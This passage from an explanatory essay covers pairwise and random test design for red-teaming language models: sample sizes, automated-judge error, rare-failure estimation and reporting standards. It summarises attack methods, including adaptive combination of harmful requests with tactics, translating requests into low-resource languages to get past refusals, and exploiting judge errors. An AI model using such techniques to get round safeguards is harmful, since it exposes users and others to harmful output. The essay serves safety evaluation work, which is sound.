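| Harm category | 12 | fraud, weapons, privacy |
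| Style of the request | 10 | direct question, fiction, claimed emergency |
| Language | 8 | English, Hindi, Swahili |
| Persona of the user | 6 | student, nurse, security researcher |
| Conversation structure | 5 | single message, gradual escalation |
| Tool access | 4 | none, web search, email, running code |

These attributes have 12 × 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 115,200 combinations but only 820 pairs of levels. A pairwise array needs at least 120 tests, because harm category and style have 120 combinations and each test covers only one of them. A three-way array needs at least 12 × 10 × 8 = 960 tests.

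Suppose a generator finds a pairwise array of 120 tests. Each pairing of harm category and style then appears exactly once, and each pairing of conversation structure and tool access appears six times on average. The array includes one in 960 full combinations and at most 31% of the 7,740 three-way combinations.

### The claim a clean run supports

If the judge flags none of the 120 answers as harmful, the red team could write:

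> The 120 tests contained every pair of listed levels at least once, and the judge flagged none of the answers. So no pair of listed levels leads to a flagged answer every time.

Several stronger claims sound similar but do not follow:

| Claim | How it could be false after a clean run |
|---|---|
| "The model is safe for every pairing of harm category and style." | Fraud requests framed as fiction succeed 30% of the time, and the array tried this pairing once. |
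| "The model refuses harmful requests in all eight languages." | It complies in Swahili when the conversation escalates gradually and it has email, and the array lacks this triple. |
| "Fewer than 1% of harmful requests succeed." | The generator chose the tests to fit together, so they are not a random sample of requests. |
| "An attack must combine at least three attributes." | Typing errors, which are not in the table, are enough on their own. |

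### One pass in a cell

A cell of this input model holds every conversation with the same six levels, however the user words the request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. They then estimated how often small open models would give a harmful answer to each version, and found that rewriting could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million attempts, though that figure is very rough. For one of its rewrites, which would belong to the same cell, the estimate was 28%.

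A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answer to a fixed wording also varies. If conversations in one cell produce a harmful answer 2% of the time, the tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the same number as for the pedestrian who leaned forward in 2% of runs.

Those runs should use different wordings. If 5% of the wordings fail 40% of the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate is still 2%. A tester who picks one wording at random and sends it 149 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. With a new random wording for each run, the chance of seeing no failure drops to 5%.

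Running every row of the array 149 times takes 17,880 conversations and gives the tester 95% confidence about any one row. The same confidence about all 120 rows at once requires 386 runs of each row under the union bound, or 46,320 conversations in total.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores fall when a model has to succeed repeatedly and on several versions of a question. Its 544 questions are easy for people and form 136 families of four closely related versions, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers required four right answers to each of the four versions, the average fell to 86%.

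Sixteen independent answers, each with a 3% error rate, would all be right about 61% of the time. The actual score is higher because a model's errors cluster on particular questions. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four versions, so a tester who tried only one of the other three would have recorded a pass. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times the researchers asked, and half from questions with mixed results. Extra wordings help find the consistent errors, while repeating the same question helps find the intermittent ones.

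These percentages do not apply to red-teaming, since the questions have right answers and the researchers kept only those that some model had already answered wrong. But models with similar single-try scores could differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

### What pairwise arrays missed in a full grid

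Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured which failures a pairwise array misses. They asked four small vision-language models 1,500 questions about images and altered both the image and the question, for example by blurring the photograph and swapping letters for similar-looking digits. The kind and strength of the image alteration and the kind and strength of the question alteration make four parameters, with 400 combinations. Because the researchers ran all 400 for every question, they could see which failures any smaller test set would have missed.

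They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without alterations and with either alteration alone. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests failed. The table gives the share of these vulnerable questions that 25 tests identified:

| Model | Random tests | Pairwise array | Strongest alterations first | Order learned from the other models |
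|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The pairwise arrays did better than random tests on every model. A likely reason is that each array included all 25 pairings of image alteration and question alteration, whereas 25 random tests include about 16. But the arrays did worse than trying the strongest alterations first. By these figures, about 16% of the questions that passed every test in an array on Qwen2.5-VL, and 13% on Qwen3-VL, would fail somewhere else in the grid.

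Chance had little effect on these failures because the models ran with randomness in their answers turned off. When the researchers reran the Qwen failures, about 90% recurred.

### Errors by the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well automated judges recognise harmful answers during attacks. The researchers attacked four open models and collected answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of them and rated 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) On a balanced sample, four other judges were right slightly more than half of the time on average. The paper probably overstates how badly judges do on ordinary answers, because one judge had already flagged every answer it used. It also doesn't estimate how often that first judge missed harmful answers, which matters most when a test run flags nothing.

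Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for correct answers that works equally well for harmful ones:

flagged share = h × s + (1 − h) × (1 − c)

where h is the true share of harmful answers, s is the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and c is its specificity (the share of safe answers it passes). If 1% of the answers are harmful, s is 80% and c is 98%, the judge flags 2.8% of them, nearly three times the true share. A tester who knows s and c can solve the formula for h:

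h = (flagged share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The denominator is close to zero for a judge that is little better than guessing, and the corrected figure then becomes very unstable.

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 70% chance of flagging at least one of the array's 120 answers, even if the model is perfect. People can check the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but this does not find the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, the tester needs 186 runs instead of 149 to have a 95% chance of detecting a 2% failure rate.

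False alarms also build up with repetition. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful questions to Llama 3.1 8B and checked the answers with the same judge that selected the answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. With randomness switched off and one answer to each question, the judge flagged 1.6% of the answers. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, it flagged at least one answer for 74% of the questions. If the judge wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions even if the model never gave a harmful answer. So the rise to 74% may come partly from false alarms.

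### Attributes nobody listed, and attackers who choose

The red team wrote the list of attributes itself. Chen and colleagues, who audited agent benchmarks for gaps, call the space of unsafe scenarios unbounded and do not claim that their tests are complete. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, lists factors that can affect a model that answers from a collection of documents, including typing errors, jargon, false assumptions in the question and several instructions at once. None of these four is in the six-attribute table. Adding them as two-level attributes would multiply the number of combinations by 16 but leave the minimum size of a pairwise array at 120, so the number of tests needed does not justify leaving them out.

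Attackers make the problem harder because they look for the combination and wording that work best. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026), an attacking model received instructions that combined harmful requests with tactics from a large collection. When a program chose the combinations at random, 9% of 10,000 attacks on Llama 3 70B succeeded. With the same requests and tactics available, 45% succeeded when the program learned from earlier results which combinations to choose. Some of the increase may not be real, because a program that learns from a judge's verdicts can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

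An attacker who finds a cell with a 2% failure rate can also keep trying. The calculation is the same as the tester's, so 149 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Attackers can also use attributes that the testers did not list. Zymet and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 refused harmful requests but engaged with them after the researchers translated them into a language with little training data. A red team that did not list language as an attribute could have reached 100% pairwise coverage without noticing this weakness, and one that listed eight languages could still miss it in a ninth.

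### If the red team samples at random

Suppose the red team instead draws 120 conversations independently, with every level equally likely, and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, it can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate under this distribution is below about 2.5%. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, the limit rises to 3.1%. The limit covers failures that depend on all six attributes or on the wording, if the team draws the wording afresh for each conversation.

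In return, the team gives up complete coverage. On average, 120 random tests miss about 136 of the 820 pairs, and any given pairing of harm category and style has a 37% chance of not being tested. To rule out with 95% confidence that a given pairing always fails, the team needs 358 random tests, compared with the 120 tests in the array.

A limit of 2.5% is weak for a service that millions of people use. If users made a million such requests a day, the result would be consistent with up to 25,000 harmful answers a day. As with rare collisions, lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests with no harmful answers.

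The limit also depends on what people ask. Real users do not divide their requests equally among eight languages, and attackers do not sample from the team's distribution. In Zymet and colleagues' experiment, random combinations succeeded 9% of the time and an adaptive program reached 45%, so even a perfect estimate of the random rate would not have predicted the adaptive one.

### Forecasting rare failures

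*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to learn about rare failures without running millions of tests. It estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the prompt has never produced one, and then studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the highest probability will be about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this pattern for a common type of distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the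 small sample.

Forecasts from 900 prompts estimated the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these trials measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the total probability of all harmful answers. The forecasts also assume that attackers do not adapt and that later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, so they cannot start from the 120 rows of a covering array.

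Other methods estimate the failure probability of a single prompt. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which is also used to estimate the probability of rare collisions. They make the model less safe by altering its internal activity, collect answers from the altered model, and reweight the harmful ones to correct for the alteration. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many for similar accuracy.

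They also used their estimates for 30% of the rewritten questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they seem to have split the questions by individual rewrite, so most of the "unseen" questions were close variants of questions in the first group. Predicting the worst cases in a new harm category would be a harder test.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a modified copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. On GPT-2 Small, after this training, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for events rarer than one in ten million. The researchers tested events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of certain words, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The method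 has not yet been shown to be as accurate for harmful actions by a large agent.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes its method of this kind as diagnostic rather than defensive. Like RACC, the methods of Angell and Yang require access to the model's internals.

### Where pairwise coverage helps

Pairwise coverage is most useful as a record of what the red team tried. If the team finishes only 110 of the 120 tests, anyone with the list of completed tests can name the missing pairs, such as privacy requests framed as fiction. Nobody can do that with a report that mentions only "10,000 diverse prompts". *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of similar methods in cybersecurity.

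An array also counteracts testers' habits. A team choosing its own prompts may write hundreds of English role-play prompts and only a few in Hindi. The array pairs every harm category with every language, so each language gets at least 12 tests. Uniform random sampling also avoids this skew, but it can still miss some pairs.

The fixed rows make it easier to compare versions of a model. O'Brien advises testers to repeat the same experiments as a system changes. One run per row is too few for a reliable comparison, because a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% would mean about five failures instead of two, which could easily be chance. The team should also add combinations that defeated earlier models, since these were the best guide in Wan and Wang's trial.

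The judge may grade the new version less accurately than the old one. In a case study by Fiedler, a judge's s + c − 1, which is 1 for perfect grading and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. A comparison that assumed equal accuracy gave high confidence in the wrong model. The red team therefore needs human labels for answers from both versions.

When a row fails, the team can use it to find the cause. Suppose the row fails in 30% of its runs. The team changes one attribute at a time and runs each changed version 20 times with new wordings, or 120 runs in all. If changing either the language or the conversation structure stops the failures, and changing any other attribute leaves the failure rate about the same, that pair is probably responsible. A version that still failed 30% of the time would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing all 20 runs.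 The team should try more than one replacement level for each attribute, because the first may cause failures of its own.

Wan and Wang traced individual failures in this way. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question had altered characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were present.

Tests of agents need an additional control. Feng and colleagues create a harmless version of each case, with the adversarial elements removed, to check that the agent can do the ordinary task. Without this check, an agent with a broken email tool would pass every test for email misuse.

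### What the report should disclose

A reader can judge the result only if the red team states how it got it. The last column gives invented values for the six-attribute example:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, safety filters and settings | the public assistant with its usual filters |
| Attributes and levels | The full list, and how the team chose it | six attributes with 45 levels |
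| Strength and coverage | The value of t, and the share of t-way combinations in the prompts as sent | t = 2, all 820 pairs |
| Exclusions | Every combination ruled out, with the reason | none |
| Repeats | Runs per row, and whether the wording changed | 149, with a new wording each time |
| Judge error | Sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled answers from this model, with confidence intervals | 80% and 98%, from 500 labelled answers |
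| Sampling distribution | How the team drew any random tests, how many it ran and how many failed | 3,000 uniform draws, 60 flagged answers, none harmful when people checked them |

Coverage should be calculated from the prompts as sent, because the model that wrote them may have left out a feature. Exclusions matter because they change the total number of pairs. If one conversation structure hid instructions in a tool's output, it could not occur without tool access, and 819 pairs would remain. To account for judge error, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

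The team should report the array and the random tests separately. In the example, people checked the 60 flagged answers from the random tests and found none harmful. By the 3/n rule, the share of answers that are both harmful and flagged is below 0.1%. With a flagging sensitivity of 80%, the limit for all harmful answers is about 0.13%. The array's 17,880 runs do not lower this limit.

The team can publish all of this without publishing the prompts. Others can check the coverage from the list of 120 rows, and keeping the wording private prevents developers from training a model to pass those exact tests. Kelly and colleagues made a similar compromise when they released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.
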